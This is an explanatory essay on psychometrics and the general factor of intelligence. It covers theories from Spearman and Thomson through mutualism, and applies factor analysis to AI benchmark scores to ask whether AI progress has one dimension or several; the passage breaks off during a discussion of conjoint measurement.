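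Such a percentage is mostly another measure of how strong the correlations are. If every pair of ten tests correlates at 0.4, the first principal component captures 46% of the variation, whatever the reason for the correlations. If the tests are unrelated, it still captures 10%, because each test accounts for a tenth of the variation.

### One ability, several, or layers of them

Spearman thought the cause was "one great common Intellective Function", which every intellectual activity draws on to some extent, along with an ability specific to that activity. His main evidence was that the correlations in the table shrink or stay level along every row and down every column. The one exception is that maths correlates slightly more with music than with pitch. One would expect such a regular decline if the measures differed only in how much they reflect one common factor.

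Spearman also argued that careless measurement makes abilities seem less closely related than they are, and demonstrated his correction for this with a shooting experiment. A man and a woman each fired repeatedly at the same sequence of numbered bands on a target. The man's hits correlated with the woman's at only 0.52. The man's own attempts correlated with each other at 0.74, and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives about 1.00, the correct result, because both had aimed at the same bands. When Spearman applied the correction to pupils, the correlation between what the measures of intelligence had in common and what the sensory tests had in common also came to about 1.00. This result is much less secure than the shooting result, because his chief correlation at the preparatory school came from only 22 boys, and dividing by small, uncertain numbers magnifies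 chance errors.

Spearman himself found an exception. Two kinds of Latin exercise shared something that two kinds of French exercise lacked, and vice versa, so he accepted that closely related activities share more than general intelligence. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone developed a method that allows any number of factors, and in 1938 he proposed seven "primary mental abilities", among them verbal comprehension, number, spatial visualisation and memory. He first treated these abilities as independent, but later allowed them to correlate. A reanalysis of his data showed that a general factor could explain them as well.

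An example with four tests shows why the data did not settle the matter. Suppose two verbal tests correlate at 0.6, as do two spatial tests, and each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.3. One explanation is that every test loads 0.55 on a general ability and 0.55 on a separate verbal or spatial ability. The general ability then contributes 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.3, to every correlation, and the separate abilities add another 0.3 within each pair. Another explanation is that there is no general ability, and each test loads 0.77 on a verbal or a spatial ability, which correlate with each other at 0.5. This gives 0.77 × 0.77, or about 0.6, within each pair and half of that between pairs. Both explanations produce the same correlations, so testing more people couldn't decide between them.

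The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model combines the two ideas in layers, with general ability at the top, about ten broad abilities in the middle and many narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, which is used to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, which is gained through learning. The model merges Raymond Cattell and John Horn's theory of broad abilities, which had no general factor, with John Carroll's 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies, which included one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also cites a 2004 comparison in which the general factors from different test batteries correlated above 0.95, strong evidence that the factor does not depend on one designer's choice of tests. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI*, from January 2026, calls the existence of the general factor "largely undisputed".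 That agreement is about the statistical pattern, however, and *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* notes that researchers still dispute what the factor means, having variously taken it to reflect mental energy or mental speed.

Howard Gardner's popular theory of multiple intelligences, from 1983, rejects the top layer. Gardner proposed separate intelligences for music, movement, understanding other people and so on, each largely independent of the others. Spearman's 1904 data count against this for musical talent, which correlated with everything else in his table at between 0.40 and 0.63. The correlation of 0.51 between music and maths still leaves room for many people who are good at one but not the other, and Spearman remarked that the best musician in the school was far from the top of the class. Gardner may be right that standard tests neglect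 valuable talents, but those talents could still be correlated with the abilities that the tests measure.

### A general factor without a general ability

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson challenged the basic idea of a hidden trait behind the scores early on. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), he showed that small, overlapping groups of causes can produce the pattern that Spearman took as proof of a general ability. His challenge contradicts Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), who write in *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"* that the idea went unchallenged for almost a century.

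Suppose 22 small mental components vary from person to person, independently of one another and by the same amount. A person's score on each of four tests is the sum of ten of these components.

| Components | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shapes | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | yes | yes | | |
| 4–6 | yes | | yes | |
| 7–9 | yes | | | yes |
| 10–12 | | yes | yes | |
| 13–15 | | yes | | yes |
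| 16–18 | | | yes | yes |
| 19 | yes | | | |
| 20 | | yes | | |
| 21 | | | yes | |
| 22 | | | | yes |

Thomson's formula gives the correlation between two tests as the number of components they share divided by the square root of the product of their component totals. Each test here uses ten components and shares three with each other test, so every correlation is 3/√(10 × 10), or 0.3. A single factor on which each test loads about 0.55 reproduces the table exactly. The first principal component captures 48% of the variation, which is typical of real test batteries. Yet these minds were constructed without any general component, since no component contributes to more than two of the four tests.

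Thomson designed ten "tests" from 145 dice. He and his students threw the full set 36 times to represent a class of 36 boys. The results passed Spearman's criterion for a general factor, although no die counted towards more than five tests. Thomson calculated that a researcher would need more than a thousand real pupils even to begin to tell his arrangement from one with a true general factor. He concluded only that, as far as the mathematics went, the existence of general ability was "an entirely open question".

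Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the dice in advance. Thomson agreed, but replied that Spearman's criterion would still wrongly accept the arrangement. He later developed a version in which the mind contains many "bonds" and each test draws on a random selection of them. If there are 100 bonds, a test that uses 64 and a test that uses 25 will share about 16, which gives a correlation of 0.4.

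Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman by pointing out that this is the same mathematics in different words. The correlation of 0.4 is also the product of two ordinary loadings, 0.8 and 0.5, and each loading is the square root of the share of bonds that the test uses. Any bond could help with any test, so Tredoux regards each one as a small piece of general ability, and the whole theory as "a gaggle of little gs". This seems right for the random version, but it's less convincing for the table above, where a component that helps only with vocabulary and arithmetic is hardly general. Thomson himself wrote in his obituary of Spearman that there probably is a general factor of intelligence, but he dropped such concessions from the last edition of his textbook.

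If bonds existed and someone could count them, they would be very useful for measuring growth, because intelligence would have a unit and a true zero. A mind with twice as many bonds would be twice as intelligent. Tredoux mentions this consequence as a weakness of the theory, because brain size and intelligence correlate at only about 0.4 among adults. Thomson never committed to a definition of a bond. He allowed that some might be inherited and others learned, and that their combined effect might not be a simple sum.

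### Abilities that help each other grow

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism in 2006. In their theory, called mutualism, abilities start out unrelated but help each other develop. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that they borrowed their mathematics from ecology, where similar equations describe species that benefit from each other:

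$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the level of ability $i$ and $a_i$ is how fast it grows. The limit $K_i$ is the level ability $i$ would reach alone, and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps it. The first part of the equation describes growth that slows as the ability nears its limit, and the second part adds the help from other abilities. Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help it receives.

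Suppose Ann and Ben both start with a limit of 6 for vocabulary, but Ann's limit for reasoning is 10 and Ben's is 6. If each ability adds a fifth of its level to the other, Ben ends up with 7.5 in both. Ann reaches 11.7 in reasoning and 8.3 in vocabulary, so her vocabulary is larger than Ben's even though they started with the same limit for it. Among many such people, with unrelated and equally variable limits, vocabulary and reasoning would correlate at 0.38. Factor analysis would then find a general factor in their adult abilities, although there was none in their starting limits.

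*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017) tested the idea on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about 18 months apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism explained the changes better than a single general ability did. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Among people who started with the same reasoning score, those with larger vocabularies tended to score higher later. This simplest form of the finding depends only on the order of scores, so it doesn't require equal units. But both studies were observational, so something outside the model, such as a good school, could have improved both abilities.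 The two abilities are also a small part of what the general factor covers.

### Bottlenecks

The psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway revived Thomson's approach in 2016 with process overlap theory. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, the theory's central claim is that each test question requires several mental processes, but no process is necessary for every question. Some processes are specific to a domain, such as words or images. Others, mainly those that direct attention and keep information in mind, are used in tests across many domains.

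Thomson's dice add up, so a high number on one makes up for a low number on another. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that in process overlap theory, strengths can make up for weaknesses only within a domain. A weak domain-general process is a bottleneck. In a simplified version, a question might require both focusing attention and updating memory, and the chance of success is the chance of managing one multiplied by the chance of managing the other. Someone who manages each 70% of the time succeeds on 49% of questions. Someone with perfect attention who manages the updating 40% of the time has the same average but succeeds on only 40%.

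The main evidence is that working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time, correlates strongly with fluid reasoning, and that experiments suggest working memory has several parts. The correlation alone would also fit a single general ability. *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower* (Petrova, 2026) describes a more telling study in *Psychology and Aging*, which found that the links between mental skills change with age and are weaker among people with higher overall intelligence. Bottlenecks could explain the weaker links, because poor attention limits performance on nearly everything, while people with excellent attention are limited mainly by particular skills. A defender of general ability could reply that able people specialise more. Either way, a general score summarises some people's abilities better than others'.

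In both mutualism and process overlap theory, the general factor is a summary. Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019), in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, call it an index of cognitive abilities rather than a psychological attribute. A cost-of-living index is similarly useful and predicts people's behaviour, but the cost of living is not a separate thing that raises the price of bread. Evidence from the brain has not settled whether the general factor is also only a summary. *Overemphasized "g"* cites a study which concluded that several brain measures determine the general factor rather than the reverse, but a single ability could also have many biological causes.

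### Differences between people and change within them

Even if Spearman was right about the cause, his method cannot detect growth. Correlations depend on how people differ from one another, so they stay the same if everyone improves equally. In the example with 22 components, suppose everyone gains five points on component 19, which only the vocabulary test uses. Every vocabulary score rises by five points, and the other three scores do not change. Now suppose everyone gains five points on all 22 components, so that all four scores rise. In both cases, the correlations, the loadings and the 48% are the same as before anyone improved. A person's score on a general factor is normally relative to the average of the people tested, so the group's average is zero each time unless researchers link one testing to the next.

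Spearman tried to remove the effect of growth from his results. Older boys tended to rank higher in school, so he compared each boy's place in class with his place in order of age, hoping to isolate "Native Capacity". The resulting correlations describe who was ahead for his age, but not what changes as a boy gets older.

In *Beyond Structure and Change*, Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences between children reveal how individual children develop. They followed four groups of Greek-speaking children, tested them at least twice, and found a general factor every time. It accounted for between 35% and 67% of the variation in scores. Changes in the scores had much less in common. In one group, a shared factor accounted for 41% of the variation in how much children changed over a year, after allowing for age and starting level, but it accounted for only 22% in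 another. A third group, of 313 children, took the tests three times, a year apart. The children who improved most in the first year were not the ones who improved most in the second, and the second year's changes had no common factor.

In the three groups that received no training, a child's initial general score was also almost unrelated to whether that child then advanced more than expected, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.12. The score did predict well who would be ahead the next year, because high scorers mostly remained high scorers. In the fourth group, 155 young children practised attention tasks over 30 sessions. Those with higher general scores tended to change across a wider range of skills, but didn't learn the attention tasks any faster.

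Measurement error may explain some of this weakness. A change is the difference between two imperfect scores, so it contains the errors of both, and random error pushes correlations towards zero. Demetriou and colleagues found that some of their change scores were very unreliable, especially for working memory. But unreliability can't easily explain the whole gap, because the gap also appeared in their attention tasks, which gave more reliable results. Across children, scores on the three trained tasks correlated at 0.72 on average. For each child's ups and downs from session to session, the correlation was 0.46, and it fell to 0.25 after the researchers removed trends and other effects of time.

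Adults show a similar mismatch from day to day. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* describes the COGITO study, in which 101 people aged 20 to 31 did twelve mental tasks on about a hundred days each. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) found that the way a person's scores on different tasks rose and fell together from day to day did not match the way scores varied together across people. The general factor describes these daily changes badly too, although they are not growth.

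The best evidence on the other side, that abilities sometimes change together, comes from ageing. *Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed on the Association between Age Differences* reports that a general factor of decline accounts for 39% of the variation in how much any given ability changes as people get older, so most of the variation in each ability's decline is not shared with the others. *Structure and Correlates of Cognitive Aging in a Narrow Age Cohort* also found a broad factor of change in older adults, and cites strong evidence for one in early childhood, but warns that many separate causes may contribute to this factor.

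How we interpret the link between education and test scores depends on our theory of general intelligence. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten varied tests at 70. People with more education scored higher at 70 than their childhood scores predicted, but the association was with specific skills rather than the general factor. If a general ability causes the scores, education apparently did not change it. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* points out that this result is unsurprising if the general factor is only a by-product of narrower abilities, since education could then act only on those abilities, which might in turn improve each other. The higher scores could reflect an increase in general intelligence only under this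 second theory.

A rise in one underlying ability should produce a recognisable pattern of gains across subjects. If Spearman's general factor rose by half a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out scores are) and nothing else changed, the loadings imply gains of 0.48 standard deviations in Classics, 0.38 in maths and 0.32 in music. A class that gained 0.48 in Classics and nothing in music would have improved at Classics rather than in general ability. The same check applies to the Flynn effect, the rise in whole populations' average test scores over much of the twentieth century.

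## Do AI systems vary along one dimension or several?

Spearman's method needs only a group of test-takers and a set of tests, so researchers have also applied it to AI systems, treating each system as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Most of these studies concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, often more consistently than people do. Two differences from human test-takers strengthen this pattern: AI systems come from different years, and their developers work on many benchmarks at once. The pattern alone therefore may not justify speaking of a single rate of AI progress.

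### One strong factor and some smaller ones

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but they concluded that three factors described the scores better than one. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which means predicting the next piece of a text. Together the three factors accounted for 82% of the variation. The sample was small and the fit rather poor, though a second method that copes better with small samples produced similar groups of tasks. Models with instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, tended to reason better (a correlation of 0.44) but to predict ordinary text worse (−0.50), so one change to a model may move two abilities in opposite directions.

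Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from a public website, where many entries are slightly altered copies of others, and kept 591 that were reasonably distinct. On 12 tests, they found a general factor and a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. The general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variation, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether this factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, as when a pupil scores higher because they studied more.

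Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 models on eight benchmarks. The first principal component, a weighted sum of the benchmark scores, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three components together captured about 97%. Within a family of similarly built models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used in training raised the first component by about the same amount. However, nobody knows whether the later increases in this component represent as much ability as the earlier ones.

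Later studies used stronger models and harder tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the data behind the ECI. David Krakauer compiled published scores for *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) both used results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers six areas of creativity, including storytelling.

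| Source | AI systems | Tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | 82% for three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for the general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% for the first component |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks from 2023 onwards | about half for the first component |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% for the first component |
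| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% for the only factor |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% for the only factor |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% for the first component |

These percentages are only roughly comparable, partly because the first component's minimum possible share is 20% with five tests and 8% with twelve. Epoch AI's tests were unusually varied, from graduate-level science questions to running a factory in a video game. The first component's share in its analysis, about half, is within the usual range for humans.

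Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a model with four dimensions, and Zhu mentions another team that counted eight. The number depends partly on which tests are used and partly on how large a factor must be to count. As with Spearman and Thurstone, several descriptions can fit the same scores.

A more practical approach is to check how much a second dimension improves predictions. Zhu hid each of four benchmarks that imitate paid work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement disappeared with a different prediction method, which was less accurate overall.

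*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed individual questions from six benchmarks, using results from more than 4,000 language models. Given one right and one wrong answer, a statistical model with a single general factor predicted which was right 90% of the time. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 95%. The separate factors predicted equally well without the general factor, but described the correlations in the data less well. The paper also found that gains from size on one benchmark can go with worse performance on another. So one number summarises language models' performance well, but misses some real differences between them.

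### What the common factor owes to time and training

Part of the common factor comes from progress over time. Unlike a group of people tested together, a typical AI sample mixes systems from several years, so any improvement between those years contributes to the correlations between test scores.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, but warns that systems released years apart differ on almost any task, which pushes such correlations up. For example, suppose that maths and writing scores are unrelated among systems from the same year, and that each has a standard deviation of 5 points. If both averages rise by 10 points a year, pooling the systems from three years also gives a correlation of 0.73, though the match with Epoch AI's figure is a coincidence.

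To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores on each benchmark over time and analysed only how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. A similar correction by Zhu lowered the first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was so wide that the true effect could be zero. Most of the common factor remains in both cases. A model that scores above the trend on one test tends to do so on others, possibly because its developer could afford more computing power.

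Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is breaking up. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released since September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. He acknowledges that the second figure comes from only four models, far too few for a factor analysis. Zhu still found one dominant factor in July 2026.

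Krakauer found other signs of specialisation by removing the general component from the scores and correlating what was left. The leftover correlations averaged −0.24, mostly because of how the component is calculated. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in it, so each model's leftovers must add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation to roughly −0.25 whatever the models are like. The differences between pairs are more informative. Contest maths correlated positively with graduate-level science (0.59), as did school arithmetic with programming (0.53), but school arithmetic and graduate-level science had a strong negative correlation (−0.80).

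Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

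Shared training could produce a general factor even in the contingent world. Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that companies optimise them for the same well-known benchmarks. A new batch of training text that contains maths, programs and history could raise test scores in all three subjects without improving any ability common to them, much as Thomson's dice produced a general factor.

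Epoch AI's evidence for the contingent world is the component its title calls "Claudiness". This was the largest component after the general one, and it combined strength at long computer tasks with weakness in vision and maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on models that write software independently, and this hadn't made them exceptional at advanced maths. However, the component barely stood out from statistical noise, and Epoch AI considers it weak evidence. But early language models beat many specialised language programs after learning only to predict ordinary web text, which looks more like the deep world.

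Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks their developers haven't prepared them for and checking whether the scores still follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues did something similar with three tests from neuropsychology. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on ordinary benchmarks. But one of the tests, a set of picture puzzles called Raven's matrices, was almost unrelated to the ordinary average (0.09). It correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another abstract puzzle test, though only six models had scores on both. With so few models, this is only a hint that abstract visual reasoning improves separately.

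If general capability is one real quantity (the "deep" world), its growth rate would describe how fast that quantity is increasing. If it instead depends on what developers choose to work on (the "contingent" world), the rate would describe how fast they are improving those abilities. Progress could then slow down for one ability and speed up for another as soon as developers changed their priorities.

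### Adding people to the comparison

A single axis fits test scores less well when people are compared with AI models. Most people do very well on the puzzles in the first ARC-AGI tests and little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many AI models have shown the opposite pattern. A single axis can't account for both results, because whoever ranks higher on it should do better on every test, apart from chance.

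In September 2026, analysts fitted one model to the test scores of both people and AI systems, giving every test-taker four abilities. These were defined by benchmarks of abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The model predicted scores left out of the analysis much better than a model with a single ability did. By its estimates, the best AI systems were above every human group on scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. They were about level with skilled generalists on practical tasks, and probably above the average person but below experts on puzzles.

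These placements are quite uncertain. The analysts had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, so they had to add assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of their ten runs gave a different answer, with the best AI systems still below the average person on puzzles. The puzzle ranking may also be out of date, since GPT-6.2 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 two months later.

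Haznitrama and colleagues found that people and models struggle with different parts of the same task. People solved 81% of Raven's matrices shown as pictures but only about 43% in a text version. The models generally did better with text. In another test, participants searched for tokens hidden in boxes and had to avoid reopening boxes they knew were empty. People had trouble remembering their moves, and their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they could see a record of those moves. The models always had this record, but several still scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the picture, although the text added no information.

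Only 11 people took the box test, and the models are from 2025, so the sizes of these gaps matter less than their pattern. Of the ten models, only GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had difficulty with roughly the same conditions as people did.

An uneven profile also makes it hard to say how close AI is to human level. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a standard based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* summarises the standard as requiring an artificial general intelligence to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Versatility is difficult to capture with an average. An assistant with full marks for nine abilities out of ten and zero for long-term memory would average 90%, but it would be useless in any job that depends on remembering last week. Giving it a perfect memory would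 raise the average only from 90% to 100%, but might multiply the number of jobs it could do.

### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

Kevin Kelly, who writes the technology blog The Technium, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He lists eight animals, including an octopus and a gorilla, and points out that nobody has scientific evidence for ranking them by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly also argues that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind can't outperform specialised ones at everything.

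The conclusion doesn't follow from the premise. A machine that was better than people on every dimension would be smarter than humans however the dimensions were weighted. Kelly seems to understand this claim, because he predicts that no single machine will do everything better than we do. He may be right, but his prediction is about machines, and it would make no sense if the comparison were meaningless. The correlations between benchmarks are also some evidence against the trade-offs he describes. Instruction tuning and Claude's profile suggest that some trade-offs exist, but models that are good at one thing are mostly good at others.

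Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, agree that intelligence isn't one simple quantity. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they also accept that AI may hit bottlenecks and plateaus. But they argue that human intelligence is complicated and limited too, and people still reached the Moon. They add that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is obvious even without a single scale, and that a similar gap could open between AI and humans.

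This reply works because people who disagree about which skills matter most will usually still agree on who is ahead when the gaps are large. Suppose humans lead chimpanzees by 90 points on each of nine skills and trail by 10 points on a tenth. Humans still come out ahead overall unless the tenth skill counts for at least 90% of the total. However, the argument doesn't include a unit of intelligence, so we can't use it to calculate how many times smarter humans are than chimpanzees, or how quickly AI is approaching a lead of that size.

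The essayist Scott Alexander (not Samuel Alexander, who proposed the ordinal numbers) defends the everyday concept of intelligence in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He thinks concepts are bundles of useful correlations. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at weightlifting, wrestling and almost any other test. Strength is a useful idea even though there may be no clear answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger. Similarly, Einstein was smarter than a toddler, though we can't necessarily say whether he was smarter than Beethoven.

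To support the comparison, Alexander notes that verbal and maths scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72, and the grip strengths of a person's two hands at 0.76. He also suggests a common cause, which is that larger brains and larger artificial networks tend to be better at a wide range of tasks if they are well arranged and have plenty to learn from. This puts him close to the deep world. But a correlation among students need not hold among very different minds. A pocket calculator, for example, is superb at arithmetic but can't write a sentence. People and AI models are much more alike than people and calculators, but their opposite results on puzzles and science questions show the same problem.

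Alexander argues that even an "intelligence explosion" is a coherent idea without a precise scale of intelligence. He imagines a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a very strong person can open it. Anyone strong enough to open it can become stronger. The example only requires that people can be ranked by strength, because opening the box depends on being above some threshold. It doesn't show how much stronger they become, or how fast.

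Kelly looked for evidence of how fast AI was improving and found that the resources going into it were growing exponentially, but saw no sign that intelligence was. The futurist Ray Kurzweil told him that AI improves by levels, and that each additional level takes exponentially more computation and complexity. Ruan and colleagues later found something similar in language models, whose general component rises steadily as computing power multiplies. This steady rise would be exponential growth if each level represented twice as much intelligence as the one before, so Kelly went too far in concluding that AI is clearly not increasing exponentially.

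### How weights change the shape of progress

If AI systems vary along several dimensions, their growth is hard to describe even when each dimension is measured on a scale with equal units and a true zero. A single score for a system with two skills, for example, has to give each skill a weight.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Yearly gains | Progress looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 10 | 20 | 40 | 10, then 20 | accelerating |
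| Skill B | 40 | 44 | 46 | 4, then 2 | slowing |
| 90% A, 10% B | 13 | 22.4 | 40.6 | 9.4, then 18.2 | accelerating |
| 50% A, 50% B | 25 | 32 | 43 | 7, then 11 | accelerating |
| 10% A, 90% B | 37 | 41.6 | 45.4 | 4.6, then 3.8 | slowing |

Both skills improve every year, so the total rises under any weighting, but the weights determine how much it rises and whether progress speeds up or slows down. Over the two years, the total more than triples if skill A counts for 90%, and rises by 23% if skill B does. Progress is steady if skill A counts for a sixth of the total, speeds up if it counts for more and slows down if it counts for less. An employer could weight the skills by how much money each one earns, but another employer might need different skills and see a different trend.

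Factor analysis calculates the weights from the data, but they still depend on someone's choice of tests. Maths has about 23% of the weight in Epoch AI's list of twelve benchmarks for its general component, because three of the twelve are maths tests. If the list had only one maths test, maths would count for much less, even though the AI systems would be the same.

Krakauer used such a component to describe growth. His scale runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring model in the sample, Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat, to 100 for the highest, OpenAI's o1-preview. GPT-4 scores 58 and its successor GPT-4o scores 86. The best score rose by about 2 points a month between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and by about 3.5 points a month between GPT-4o and o1-preview, which is consistent with his report that growth accelerated around the middle of 2024.

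That acceleration was measured on a scale that weights five benchmarks nearly equally. Over the whole sample, scores on MATH, a set of contest problems, rose by about 34 percentage points a year, while scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose by about 9. A scale that gave more weight to MMLU would show much slower growth. The scale's zero is set at the weakest model with scores on all five tests, so the scale doesn't show that GPT-4o is one and a half times as capable as GPT-4.

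## Do test scores show how fast human intelligence grows?

People want to use mental tests to measure rates of growth. They want to know how much a child learned in a year, whether one group of pupils is catching up with another, and whether today's adults are brighter than their grandparents were. Psychologists have worked on this problem for more than a century, and several explicitly looked for a scale with equal units and a true zero.

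### How an IQ score is made

An IQ score is a rank that a test publisher has turned into a number. For the WAIS-5, the newest version of Wechsler's adult test, the publisher tested 2,020 Americans in 2023 and early 2024, with 180 people in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each older band (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024, *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*). A new test-taker's score depends on where their marks would have ranked in their own band. The publisher converts ranks to scores using a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so beating half of the band gives an IQ of 100, beating 84% gives 115, and beating 98% gives 130.

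An IQ of 140 means doing better than about 99.6% of people the same age, and an IQ of 70 means doing better than about 2%. These scores are ranks, so the first is not twice the second. An IQ of zero would mean a rank so low that the curve predicts one such person in about 76 billion, not a complete lack of intelligence. If the publisher had chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 767 and 300, a ratio of 2.6 instead of 2.

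The steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are also equal only because the publisher assumed a bell curve. The scores are based on people's ranks, which fit any other curve just as well. Intelligence might be spread out like height, which roughly follows a bell curve, or more like income, which doesn't. If it were more like income, people scoring 100, 115 and 130 might have 1, 2 and 4 units of intelligence, and the second step would be twice the first. Scores near the top depend almost entirely on the assumed curve, because only about one person in 260 should score 140 or more, and a band of 180 people may well contain nobody who does.

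Going back to the raw marks doesn't help. Wright (1997) points out in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* that Stevens classed them as ordinal in 1959, and listed standardised scores under interval scales with a question mark. Wright compares counting right answers to counting apples of different sizes, because the count is not an amount of anything.

IQ also doesn't show growth directly, because it compares each child with others of the same age. A child who scores 100 at age 7 and at 12 has learned a lot, but has only kept pace with other children. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, note that scaling scores by age flattens children's growth by definition. Publishers reset the average to 100 with each new edition, which hides any change in the population as a whole. To measure growth, researchers have to link the scales for different ages or compare old norms with new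 ones.

### Whether mental traits come in amounts

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that psychologists should have tested whether intelligence comes in amounts before looking for a unit to measure it. Length is easy to test because two rods laid end to end match a longer rod, but two people's intelligence can't be combined this way. It might be possible to rank people on a trait that doesn't come in amounts, and then even a better test could never measure that trait in equal units.

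Michell partly blames Stevens, who defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule. Under that definition, scoring by any rule counts as measurement. Wright complains that people use the definition "to support all kinds of mathematical abuse".

In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a way to test for amounts without putting anything end to end. Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, applies when two things jointly affect a result. On a school test, these could be the pupil's ability and the easiness of the question. The theory uses only the order of the results. The success rates below are invented.

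| | Hard questions | Medium questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pupils | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Middling pupils | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Strong pupils | 50% | 80% | 90% |

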